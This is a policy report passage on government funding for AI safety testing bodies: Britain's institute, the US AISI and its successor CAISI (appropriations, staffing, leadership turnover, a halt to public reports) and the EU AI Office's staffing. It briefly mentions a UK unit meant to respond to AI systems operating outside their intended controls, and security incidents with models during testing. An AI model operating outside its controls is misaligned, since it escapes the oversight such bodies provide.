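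Security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing had increased pressure on governments over the summer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 24 October the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, part of a package that the new chancellor, John Healey, included in his Budget four days later. The money would support testing, research and the development of technical standards for reducing risks, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

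The sum is half the size of the four-year settlement, but HM Treasury listed it without a timetable. If the institute receives it in equal annual payments from 2027–28 to 2029–30, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If the payments start a year earlier, in 2026–27, its budget will rise to £90 million a year.

If all the money arrives by March 2030, the institute will have £360 million for the four years, well above the £260 million implied by the 2023 promise. Even with inflation of 2 percent a year, £100 million in 2029–30 would be worth about £94 million in 2026–27 prices. The institute could afford to keep growing, which it could not have done on the earlier plan.

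The institute received about a sixth of Healey's package for AI safety and British technology firms, which came to more than £700 million. The rest included funding for several new bodies with related work. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit would detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. A £70 million centre would look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A £100 million biosecurity laboratory would use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to run their models.

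These bodies could take over some of the institute's work, particularly incident response, and leave it freer to concentrate on evaluations. They may also try to hire the same small group of cybersecurity and biology specialists. If so, the government would be bidding against itself, and part of the new money would go on higher pay for people it already employed.

The allocations to 2030 may change again before they run out. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to another spending review, in which ministers can decide whether to continue the higher level of funding after the £120 million has been spent.

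## The US AI Safety Institute's first money, 2023 to 2025

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) began in November 2023, the same month as Britain's institute, but without any money of its own. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, which gave NIST many AI tasks. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then announced that NIST would also lead the new institute.

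Fiscal year 2024 had already begun, and the government was running on a stopgap continuing resolution, so NIST had to start the institute with staff and money it already had. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) lists a base budget of $35 million and 28 posts for AI research, standards and testing. NIST's research account had also carried over $145.7 million from earlier years, though it is unclear how much of that was available for new work.

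In February 2024 the institute got a director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had been an economic adviser in the White House. Elham Tabassi, who already worked at NIST, became chief technology officer. AIwire (2024) reported that Kelly said the first priority would be the tasks in Biden's order. The technology news site VentureBeat noted at the time that the source of the institute's funding was still unclear.

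### The $10 million in the 2024 budget

In January 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million to help establish the institute. The appropriations package that Biden signed on 9 March included the $10 million, according to Ripon Advance. Four of the institute's supporters, two Democrats and two Republicans, welcomed the money as "initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

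The $10 million was to come from NIST's existing research budget. In a June 2024 budget update, NIST's Christopher Szakal described the instruction as "Reprogram up to $10M", meaning that NIST was to move at most that amount from other purposes within the same account.

Congress had meanwhile cut that research budget from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. If the institute got the full $10 million, NIST's other research would have $43.3 million less than the year before, a drop of almost 5 percent.

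Even so, the instruction was useful to NIST as a form of permission. In its report on the following year's bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2024) expected agencies to give at least 15 days' notice before moving money to create a new programme or to enlarge an existing one by more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever was less. By naming the institute, Congress signalled that it would accept a transfer of $10 million, 20 times the $500,000 threshold.

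NIST's total budget fell by 10 percent, from $1,627.3 million to $1,460.0 million. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, blamed this cut for serious problems in NIST's AI work. More than half of the reduction was in earmarks, projects chosen by members of Congress, and that money only passes through NIST to outside organisations. NIST's own programmes lost $75.5 million, or about 6 percent, so the total overstates the damage.

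That led NIST to freeze hiring and let go of students and postdoctoral researchers, its director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing in May (Axios, 2024). They had been working on standards for electric vehicles, clinical medicine and biology. It is unclear whether the freeze applied to US AISI, but the institute was trying to build a team while NIST was shrinking.

### The request for 2025

Two days after signing the 2024 law, Biden sent Congress a much larger request for 2025. NIST asked for another $47.7 million and 44 posts for AI, which would have brought its AI work to $82.7 million and 72 posts. The institute was one of two parts of this plan. The other included general research on evaluations, new testing infrastructure and help for organisations using NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. NIST did not divide the money between the two parts.

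Several other figures in circulation could easily be mistaken for the institute's budget. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, described $65 million for AI work across the Commerce Department. Locascio (2024) put the combined amount for the executive order and the institute at $50.0 million in written testimony, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, treated the $50 million as money for the institute alone in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024).

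Research contracts and grants for work outside NIST would have taken $27.5 million of the $47.7 million, or 58 percent. Pay and benefits for new staff would have taken $5.7 million in the first year. The new staff would have included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and ten social scientists. The highest planned salary was $163,796, well below what a leading AI company could offer.

NIST also told Congress that, with the increase, it expected to evaluate three benchmarks on new AI testbeds in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029. It expected to evaluate none in any year without the increase. Agencies requesting money have a reason to make the difference look large, and NIST would still have had its $35 million base. But the forecast suggests that NIST did not expect to build much new testing infrastructure from existing funds.

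Locascio told the May hearing that NIST would meet all its deadlines under the executive order. According to Axios, she said things would be "very, very tough" after that unless the institute got more money.

The Senate was more receptive than the House. The Senate committee's bill fully funded the request for the institute, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Computing Research Association (2024) reported more exactly that the committee had provided "up to the requested levels", which again set only a maximum. The House committee proposed $45 million less for NIST as a whole than the agency had received in 2024.

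Supporters also tried to give the institute a basis in law. Senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024, and House members introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in September. Committees approved both bills, but neither became law before that Congress ended, so the executive branch, which had created US AISI, could still reorganise it.

### A grant for modernising technology

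In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund awarded the institute another $10 million. The fund exists mainly to help federal agencies replace old computer systems. Its other awards that year included funding for a new weather service website and electronic health records at a veterans' retirement home.

The Technology Modernization Fund could support US AISI because other agencies needed help adopting AI. In *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, presented the institute as a central testing resource for agencies that had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. The money would pay for evaluation tools, tests of models and their safeguards, guidance and research. Tests for dangerous capabilities could fit within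 this work, but the institute had to justify its work partly by its usefulness to government offices.

The award also came in stages. The Technology Modernization Fund releases money as projects reach agreed milestones, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024). A table in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a $5.7 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in 2024. This was probably the first part of the institute's award, although the table does not name the project. NIST recorded the same amount as uncommitted when the fiscal year ended in September, which suggests that it had not started using the money.

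A grant like this could pay for software or a contract. It was less suitable for permanent staff, because the institute would need other money for their salaries once the grant ran out.

### The full-year continuing resolution

Congress never agreed on a regular budget for 2025. On 15 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, President Trump signed a continuing resolution that held most accounts at their 2024 level until the end of September. He had already revoked the executive order that NIST had based its request on.

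Removing earmarks cut NIST's research account by $223 million, or 20.6 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). The budget for NIST's own research stayed at $857.2 million. This was still a cut in real terms, since NIST had asked for $26 million just to cover rising costs in the account.

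The $47.7 million increase had disappeared by June 2025, when Szakal reported in an update that NIST planned to invest $10 million from its research budget in AI, the same amount as the year before. The plan did not mention the institute, which became CAISI that month. The money was meant for research, testing methods, technical guidance and standards, so some of it could have paid for work in other parts of NIST.

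| Date | Amount | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Up to $10 million | US AISI | NIST could take it from its research budget |
| March 2024 | $47.7 million | An increase for all NIST's AI work | Congress did not provide it |
| July 2024 | $10 million | US AISI, as a resource for other agencies | The fund awarded it for release in stages |
| June 2025 | $10 million | NIST's AI work | NIST planned to take it from its research budget |

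The sums in the table, excluding the rejected request, total $30 million for two fiscal years. The institute probably received less, because one sum was a ceiling, another depended on milestones and the last might have been shared. The total also leaves out any help from NIST staff paid from the original $35 million AI budget, so it isn't the institute's full cost.

### What the institute could do

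US AISI stretched its budget by relying on experts paid by other organisations. On 8 February 2024, NIST (2024) announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, research groups and civil society organisations to support the institute. This gave a small team access to far more specialists than it could have hired. But many members had a commercial interest in the guidance they were helping to write, and the institute still needed its own staff to organise the work and judge the advice.

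The institute spent much of its first year writing guidance. By April 2024 NIST had published four drafts for public comment, including documents on generative AI and synthetic content. According to a NIST timeline (2024), the executive order also required work on benchmarks, test environments and guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This work could improve evaluations later, but it needed the same staff as tests of new models.

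On 29 August the institute signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let evaluators examine major new models before release. NIST called the agreements the first of their kind. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, publishing the results in November and December respectively. The tests covered biological knowledge, hacking and software development. The American institute benefited from sharing the work because its British counterpart was larger and better funded.

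In November the institute also formed a taskforce with other parts of government, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The members agreed to lend experts and technical facilities for tests related to national security. NIST could hardly have built the same range of expertise in nuclear weapons, biology and cyberattacks on a $10 million budget. But these specialists had other jobs, and their own agencies could call them back.

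The institute therefore did more than would be expected on its budget. Two joint evaluations in late 2024 were a reasonable start for an organisation that had appointed its director in February, but a much weaker basis for testing every important new model, especially if companies released several at once.

### Failing buildings and departing staff

NIST's buildings were another competing demand for money. In her May 2024 testimony, Locascio cited an estimate from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that about 63 percent of NIST's research facilities failed to meet federal standards for acceptable buildings. Power failures and roof leaks had damaged scientific equipment. One outage destroyed an electron microscope worth $6 million, and a leak destroyed another worth $2.5 million, according to the American Institute of Physics. Together, the two microscopes were worth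 almost as much as the institute could receive from NIST's research budget in a year.

NIST's repair backlog exceeded $1 billion. Physics World reported that a National Academies panel endorsed a plan for an extra $300–400 million a year over a decade, plus another $120–150 million a year to prevent more deterioration. Congress cut the money for NIST's own facilities from $130 million in 2023 to $87.8 million in 2024 and kept it at that level in 2025.

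Leaking roofs matter less for testing language models than for electron microscopy. Evaluators often run models on other organisations' computers, but they still need reliable networks, and Locascio had asked for money to modernise NIST's network, partly to meet AI's demands. Congress funds buildings through a separate account, so NIST could not simply have spent the institute's $10 million on repairs. The greater risk to the institute was that its funding request had to compete with urgent building safety work when Congress set NIST's total budget.

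Staff losses affected the institute more directly. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 neither NIST nor US AISI had a permanent leader. Locascio had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation that coordinates standards, and Kelly had just announced that she was leaving.

That month there were reports that NIST would dismiss about 500 probationary employees, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). Probationary employees are usually recent recruits, so an institute barely a year old was especially exposed. By May, Szakal reported, NIST had lost about 420 employees through resignation offers, early retirement, buyouts and cuts to probationary staff. That was roughly one in eight, if NIST had about 3,400 staff beforehand, as VentureBeat had reported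 in 2024.

Szakal did not give a figure for the institute. It depended on the rest of NIST for recruitment, contracts and computer systems. Delays in those services could affect its work even if it kept most of its evaluators, because a small programme has few people to spare.

### Arguments over the institute's size

At the May 2024 hearing, Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, praised NIST's work on AI but worried that new duties would take attention away from its core programmes. "While mighty, NIST is a small agency, and its resources are spread exceptionally thin," he said (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*).

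The 2024 budget supported his concern. NIST had to fund the institute while cutting other research, including unrelated work on clinical standards. This was a good reason not to expand the institute without extra funding, but a weaker argument against the 2025 request, which would have provided that funding. Lawmakers also had to stay within spending limits they had agreed in 2023, so more money for NIST could have meant less for another agency.

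A separate argument supported keeping the institute's work voluntary. NIST is not a regulator, and it usually develops standards with the companies that will use them. Firms may share information about weaknesses in their products more freely with an agency that cannot fine them. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic showed that the institute could get access without compulsory powers. Other developers might still refuse to cooperate, however, and these two might stop if a test threatened a valuable product launch.

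Supporters of a larger budget generally accepted this voluntary approach. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, joined a coalition that included industry and academic groups in asking Congress to fully fund the 2025 request. The coalition wanted NIST to develop standards, test methods and objective evaluations. Companies had their own reasons to support this work, since common tests could reassure customers and might reduce pressure for stricter rules.

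In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation was still pressing for the $47.7 million, arguing that continued underfunding would force NIST to choose between its employees' safety and its core research. When Kelly left, she said that no other group in the federal government could match the institute's technical skill. She was not a neutral judge, but her point raised a real problem with running the institute on temporary grants and borrowed staff. If its few specialists left, the government could not quickly replace them, even if Congress later provided the money.

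## CAISI's $10 million and the contest over its 2027 budget

The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the centre was expected at the time to turn away from AI safety and help the industry move faster. But its staff kept testing models under the new name and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In May 2026 they were still signing testing agreements with American companies.

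The stated purpose did change. In slides on the 2027 budget, Gates and Szakal put economic aims first: faster innovation, wider use of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Testing came after these aims and covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, the most capable Chinese models and the general state of AI progress.

US AISI had already tested models for hacking skill and biological knowledge, so much of the work carried over to CAISI. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is the same whether the aim is public safety or national advantage. The aim matters more in choosing what to test next and who sees the results.

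### What the 2026 law gave

CAISI received its first budget under its new name in the appropriations law for fiscal year 2026. The House passed the law by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Those margins are weak evidence of CAISI's popularity, because the law also funded NASA, the FBI and the census.

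CAISI's maximum of $10 million is part of the $55 million minimum for all of NIST's AI work, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Some reports have attributed the whole $55 million to CAISI, which is at least five and a half times its actual share. The other $45 million or more pays for AI work elsewhere in NIST. Some of that work may help CAISI's evaluators, but CAISI's managers don't control the money.

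The $10 million ceiling was the same one Congress had set for US AISI in 2024, despite two years of rapid progress in AI. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing, contractors or secure rooms. The $250,000 is an assumption, but a centre that paid much less would struggle to compete with AI companies for staff.

Gates and Szakal gave NIST's own figure for CAISI's starting point in the 2027 request as $11.0 million, $1.0 million above the most that Congress had allowed under the 2026 line. They did not explain the difference. NIST may have counted some staff or services that it pays for from other lines, or it may have calculated the base before Congress settled the 2026 law. Either way, CAISI had roughly $10 million or $11 million a year, unless NIST chose to spend less.

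### From $28 million to "up to $15,000,000"

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the president requested $28.0 million for CAISI, about two and a half times its base budget. The $17.0 million increase was the entire increase NIST planned for AI.

| Stage | For CAISI | For NIST as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 law, January 2026 | Up to $10 million | $1,847.1 million |
| NIST's base for the 2027 request | $11.0 million | – |
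| President's 2027 request, April 2026 | $28.0 million | $854.0 million |
| House committee, May 2026 | Up to $15 million, including grants on chip security | $1,299.8 million |
| Senate committee, November 2026 | No figure in the majority's summary | $1.1 billion |

The request for CAISI was an exception to the cuts in the president's budget, which would have reduced funding for NIST's own research from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If CAISI had grown as planned, the rest of that research budget would have shrunk by $131.7 million, or almost 16 percent. Those cuts could also have affected the NIST services that CAISI relies on, slowing the centre's work even as its own budget grew.

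The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) recommends almost $1.3 billion for NIST, about $446 million more than the president requested. It recommends no more than $15 million for CAISI, which is less than the president requested. Much of the extra money for NIST is for local projects that members of Congress chose. These would get $274.6 million, 18 times CAISI's maximum. NIST's own research would get $725.4 million, slightly less than in the request.

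CAISI was one of the larger AI items in the same committee report, but it would get less than the $25 million for forensic science. A programme to train firefighters and police to fly drones would get up to $8 million, and standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA would get up to $6 million.

The $15 million would also have to cover a new grant programme for research on hardware security and "secure location verification for AI chips", followed by voluntary standards based on the results. Location verification means checking where a chip is, for instance by timing how quickly it responds to a trusted server. This could reveal that chips an American company sold to a buyer in one country have been smuggled into another.

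That would help the government enforce its export controls, but has little to do with finding out what a model can do. The committee did not say how large the grant programme should be. If NIST spent $5 million on it, CAISI would have at most $10 million for everything else, the same as its ceiling for 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, looks like a more natural source for the money. The same report would raise the bureau's budget by $215 million, to $450 million.

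The committee also wanted NIST to write a framework for securing AI systems throughout their use, covering supply chains, model validation and continuous monitoring. NIST would also have to consult on the risks of open-source models and publish guidance. Both were due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The committee tied the framework to work done through CAISI, but did not require the centre's staff to write all of it. CAISI has perhaps a few dozen people, so producing two sets of guidance in six months could easily take time away from testing.

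The Senate appropriations committee published draft bills much later, on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. In *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, McKenzie (2026) wrote that this ended a long delay for the science agencies. The summary in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the money should support. The introduction to the committee's explanatory statement also mentions AI, alongside quantum information science and weather research. Neither the summary nor the introduction gives an amount for CAISI.

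CAISI's share of the $1.1 billion is hard to guess, partly because the summary does not make clear whether the total includes local projects, which accounted for more than a third of NIST's budget in 2026. Without those projects, NIST received $1,183.9 million that year and would receive $1,025.2 million under the House bill. If the Senate's $1.1 billion also excludes them, it falls about halfway between those amounts. That could fund a larger CAISI, but senators could just as well use the money to protect other laboratories.

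### Under the stopgap

Congress had not agreed on a 2027 budget when the fiscal year began, so the government has been running on a continuing resolution. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, noted on 19 November in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the resolution would expire on 11 December and that negotiators had not settled the amounts or the conditions.

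CAISI therefore entered December 2026 with neither the $28 million nor the $15 million. At the 2026 rate of $10 million a year, it gets about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. At the rate in the president's request, it would have received about $5.5 million. NIST's research funds do not expire, so it can add money left over from earlier years, but that money is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. A continuing resolution also usually bars new activities, so NIST would probably have to wait for a full budget before starting the grants on chip security.

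Another stopgap would extend this position, and one lasting the full year, as in 2025, could hold CAISI near $10 million until the end of September 2027. If Congress passes nothing by the deadline, NIST will lose its authority to spend new money and will have to send many employees home. Only a full agreement is likely to bring a significant increase. The House figure is a maximum of $15 million, so anything higher would depend on the Senate or on a deal between the two chambers.

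The extra $17.0 million for CAISI is tiny by the standards of these negotiations. In mid-November the administration raised its request for modernising air traffic control from $30.1 billion to $50.1 billion within a week, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. CAISI's increase is about one three-thousandth of the larger sum. Negotiators could easily agree to it, but they could also forget it or trade it for something a member cares about more.

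If Congress again funded CAISI with "up to" a set amount, the centre might not receive all of it, even if the final figure was generous. The House committee would require agencies to submit spending plans and report each quarter on money they had not yet committed. Members of the Senate committee, worried that agencies were delaying or redirecting funds, also strengthened the reporting rules in their drafts. Such rules could show whether NIST was spending CAISI's share, but setting a minimum instead of a maximum would be a simpler way to get the money to the centre.

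### The authorisation bill

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for six years, or $120 million in total, but it would not provide any of the money. As a target for appropriators, $20 million falls between the House appropriators' $15 million and the president's $28 million. It could work against supporters of a larger CAISI, since anyone who thought $28 million excessive could point out that the centre's own supporters had suggested less. The annual amount would also not rise with inflation. If inflation were 2 percent a year, $20 million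 in 2032 would buy what $18.1 million bought in 2027.

Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" for the responsibilities the centre would have. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the full House. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also supported a higher figure but did not want choosing a number to delay the bill.

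At an assumed $250,000 per technical employee, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, before any spending on computing. The smaller staff could test a selection of important models and write guidance, while the larger might be able to test most major releases and study how models behave after companies start using them. Congress would have to decide which it wanted before anyone could work out the right amount, and the committee put that decision off. Obernolte's admission was candid. Neither the $15 million nor the $28 million figure came with a public estimate of how many models CAISI should test or what each test would cost, though both look more exact.

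Obernolte gave a similar reason for withdrawing his proposal to remove the bill's cap on technical experts, saying the right number was still unclear. A cap could matter more than the budget. If appropriators gave CAISI $100 million and the cap stayed low, the centre would have to spend most of the increase on contractors, computing and grants.

The committee approved several other AI bills the same day, and some of them would give NIST more to do. One would create a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems. Others dealt with tracing the origin of digital content and documenting how models work. Obernolte was also drafting a broader law with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which would establish CAISI in law, set rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Joining a larger package might help the centre's bill pass Congress, but it might also cause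 the bill to fail, because overriding state laws is far more controversial than letting NIST test models.

### Who asked for more

In April 2026, shortly before the House committee released its report, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), sent House appropriators a letter with 26 signatories. They included Carnegie Mellon University, Public Knowledge, the software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body. The signatories wanted Congress to fund NIST and CAISI above the 2026 level, and they correctly attributed the $55 million to NIST and the $10 million to CAISI.

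The signatories did not suggest an amount. That probably made it easier for universities, companies and safety groups to sign together, but it left the committee free to satisfy them with a small increase, such as a ceiling of $15 million. They argued mainly from competitiveness, with public trust and safety as supporting points. This was shrewd because the administration had presented CAISI's work in much the same terms.

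By August, OpenAI had joined the calls for more money and support for the centre, the Associated Press reported in the article carried by ABC News. Companies rarely lobby for a bigger budget for the people who test their products, but a voluntary federal tester is easier for a company to deal with than fifty sets of state rules. OpenAI may still be right about the budget, because a badly funded tester can miss dangers in a model that the company would want to know about, and can delay a release if it has no staff free to run the tests.

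By the summer, the president, the chairman of the House Science Committee, the sponsor of the authorisation bill, a broad coalition and one of the largest AI companies had all supported more money for CAISI. The House appropriators had offered a smaller increase. Meanwhile, the centre was in trouble for reasons unrelated to its budget.

### Two directors in a few months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's new director, but he lasted only four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

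An ordinary background check might have found a conflict of interest, and a former employee of one developer does need careful handling when he tests its rivals' models. Britain handled Ian Hogarth's conflict of interest in 2023 by having him agree to sell shares. If the reason in Washington was hostility to a former employer, selling shares would not have helped. Other candidates would also have reason to worry, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a handful of companies.

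Chris Fall replaced Burns. When CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May, Fall said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI. The same month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about those agreements without explanation. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies have promised, though it does not cancel the agreements.

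Fall resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director, and the Associated Press reported other departures. An acting director who also runs a large agency can keep the work going, but is less likely to have time to recruit specialists, negotiate with developers over access or argue for CAISI's share of NIST's money, all of which a centre with a budget ceiling needs.

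The turnover also weakens the case for a quick increase. A centre that has just lost its director and some of its staff may struggle to spend $28 million well in the first year. But candidates for director will want to know what resources they would have, so delaying the money until the centre settles could prolong the instability.

### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while officials put Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier, into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report, which described a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models before release and how much of that work the public should see.

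The instruction covered CAISI's public reviews in general, although evaluators can usually describe what a model can do without explaining how to repeat it. There was a reasonable argument for withholding some results, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a simulated network could help a criminal do the same. The order had also brought the National Security Agency further into testing, and classified work cannot be published.

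The pause also lasted longer than its stated reason would suggest. The White House finished the framework for voluntary testing in August, but CAISI was still not publishing its research in November. Some of its work became public in October, when Scale, a partner, released its chemistry benchmark. But a benchmark shows the questions evaluators ask, not how any particular model answered them in the government's tests.

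Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter released by his office on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that publication helps American companies that build models and benchmarks, and he credited the centre with showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and where they had security weaknesses (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026).

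This argument was awkward for the administration to answer because comparing American and Chinese models was one of the tasks it had given CAISI. According to the Associated Press, Congress asked about the missing reports in August, more than a month after Budd's letter.

The halt also affects the budget. Appropriators choosing between $15 million and $28 million would normally want to see what CAISI had produced with $10 million. If the reports stay inside the government, members of Congress can still ask for private briefings, but universities and advocacy groups cannot check the methods or tell Congress whether the work is good. Staff may also object, since many researchers take public jobs partly for the chance to publish.

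### Closer to the White House

In October, *The Information* reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' summary, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the report also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns.

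By then the centre had its present name, CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. He has also set up a Super Intelligence Force. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department in November, when the Associated Press reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could make the centre's findings political. Officials might soften or bury a result that embarrassed a favoured company or complicated the president's hands-off approach to the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such positions. Informal reporting is a further problem because an instruction given in conversation may leave no record for Congress to request.

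Others saw an opportunity, because officials who work near the president may find it easier to get companies to respond, borrow experts from other departments and win budget disputes than staff at a small centre inside a measurement agency. Several offices now have a part in testing AI, and somebody has to coordinate them. In September Trump asked the leading developers to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check that they do. CAISI would be an obvious choice to do the checking.

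So far there is more evidence for the critics' view. The White House removed a director and restricted what the centre could publish, both after Lutnick reportedly brought in Kratsios and Cairncross or at about the same time. No one has shown that the White House changed a finding, but the halt to publication makes such a change hard to detect. The hope of more money rests mainly on the $28 million request, which the president sent to Congress in April, months before the officials moved or the name changed. The request shows that the administration was willing to pay for a larger centre, but because it came before those changes, it is not evidence that closeness to the White House brings more money. By early December Congress had not provided the funds.

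The move could even leave CAISI with fewer resources. If three senior officials go to work at the White House while NIST keeps paying their salaries, CAISI will lose part of its small budget as well as people it would struggle to replace. If the White House pays them, CAISI will keep the money but still have to find successors.

Congress could make such changes harder to carry out quietly. Under the House Appropriations Committee's report, an agency would have to notify the appropriators in writing at least 30 days before using its 2027 money to relocate employees or to reorganise or rename an office. The committee also warned that if agencies disregarded its wishes, it might write detailed limits into law and take away their freedom to move funds. CAISI could then have a budget line that the White House could not redirect without first asking Congress.

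## The EU AI Office: staff posts, hiring and outside contracts

The EU budget gives no figure for the AI Office, whereas the American appropriations committees name one for CAISI. The Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, and its size depends on how many people the department may employ and which budget line pays them. Any estimate of its cost has to start from headcounts, and several conflicting ones are in circulation.

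### From ten posts to a hundred

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission left enforcement to national authorities and estimated that the work at EU level would need ten staff. In December 2023 the Parliament and the member states agreed on a far more centralised system. According to the Commission's *Draft amending budget No 1 to the general budget 2024* (2024), that system would need about 100 people once it was fully running, of whom 20 would be officials and 80 external staff. External staff include contract agents and experts on loan from national governments.

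The Commission could find the 20 officials by moving people from other work, but it said that finding the other 80 staff the same way would put important activities at risk. Since 2021 it had followed a policy of "stable staffing", meeting new needs from its existing workforce, and the EU's administrative budget had no room for more people. It therefore proposed rewording the notes on a budget line in Digital Europe, the EU's programme for digital technology, so that the line could be used to pay AI Office staff. The draft budget containing this proposal added €5.8 billion in spending commitments, mostly for Ukraine, but no money for the Office.

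The Digital Europe money was meant for projects in areas such as cybersecurity and supercomputing. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported from the minutes of a meeting that Denmark, Finland and Sweden had asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it was not counting on any additional financing in the EU's long-term budget to 2027.

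External staff are also cheaper. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, budgets €4.86 million a year for 48 external staff and €0.94 million for five officials, or about €101,000 for each external employee and €188,000 for each official. These are planning averages rather than salaries. At these rates, an extra €1 million a year would pay for about ten contract agents or five officials.

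### What the €46.5 million covers

The figure most often quoted as the AI Office's budget is €46.5 million. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the think tank CFG, describes it as "setup funding" reallocated from existing budgets, but does not say which years it covered or which programme provided it. Others have repeated the figure without those details. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares it with Britain's initial £100 million and calls the British sum more than double.

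Most likely, the €46.5 million covers 2024 to 2027 and comes largely from Digital Europe. In January 2024 the Commission sent the Parliament and the Council a revised financial statement for those years, which charged external staff and computer systems to Digital Europe and officials to the administrative budget. At the rates in the Omnibus proposal, 80 external staff and 20 officials would cost €11.9 million a year, or about €47 million over four years, which is close to the €46.5 million.

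The match could be a coincidence, because the Commission did not expect to have all 100 people until 2025 and the plan also had to cover computer systems. But if this reading is right, the Office's "budget" was about €11.6 million a year, nearly all of it for staff. That figure would exclude people who already worked on AI at the Commission before the Office opened, so it would understate the whole Office's cost and make the amount left for testing look larger than it was.

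### Staff by date and by unit

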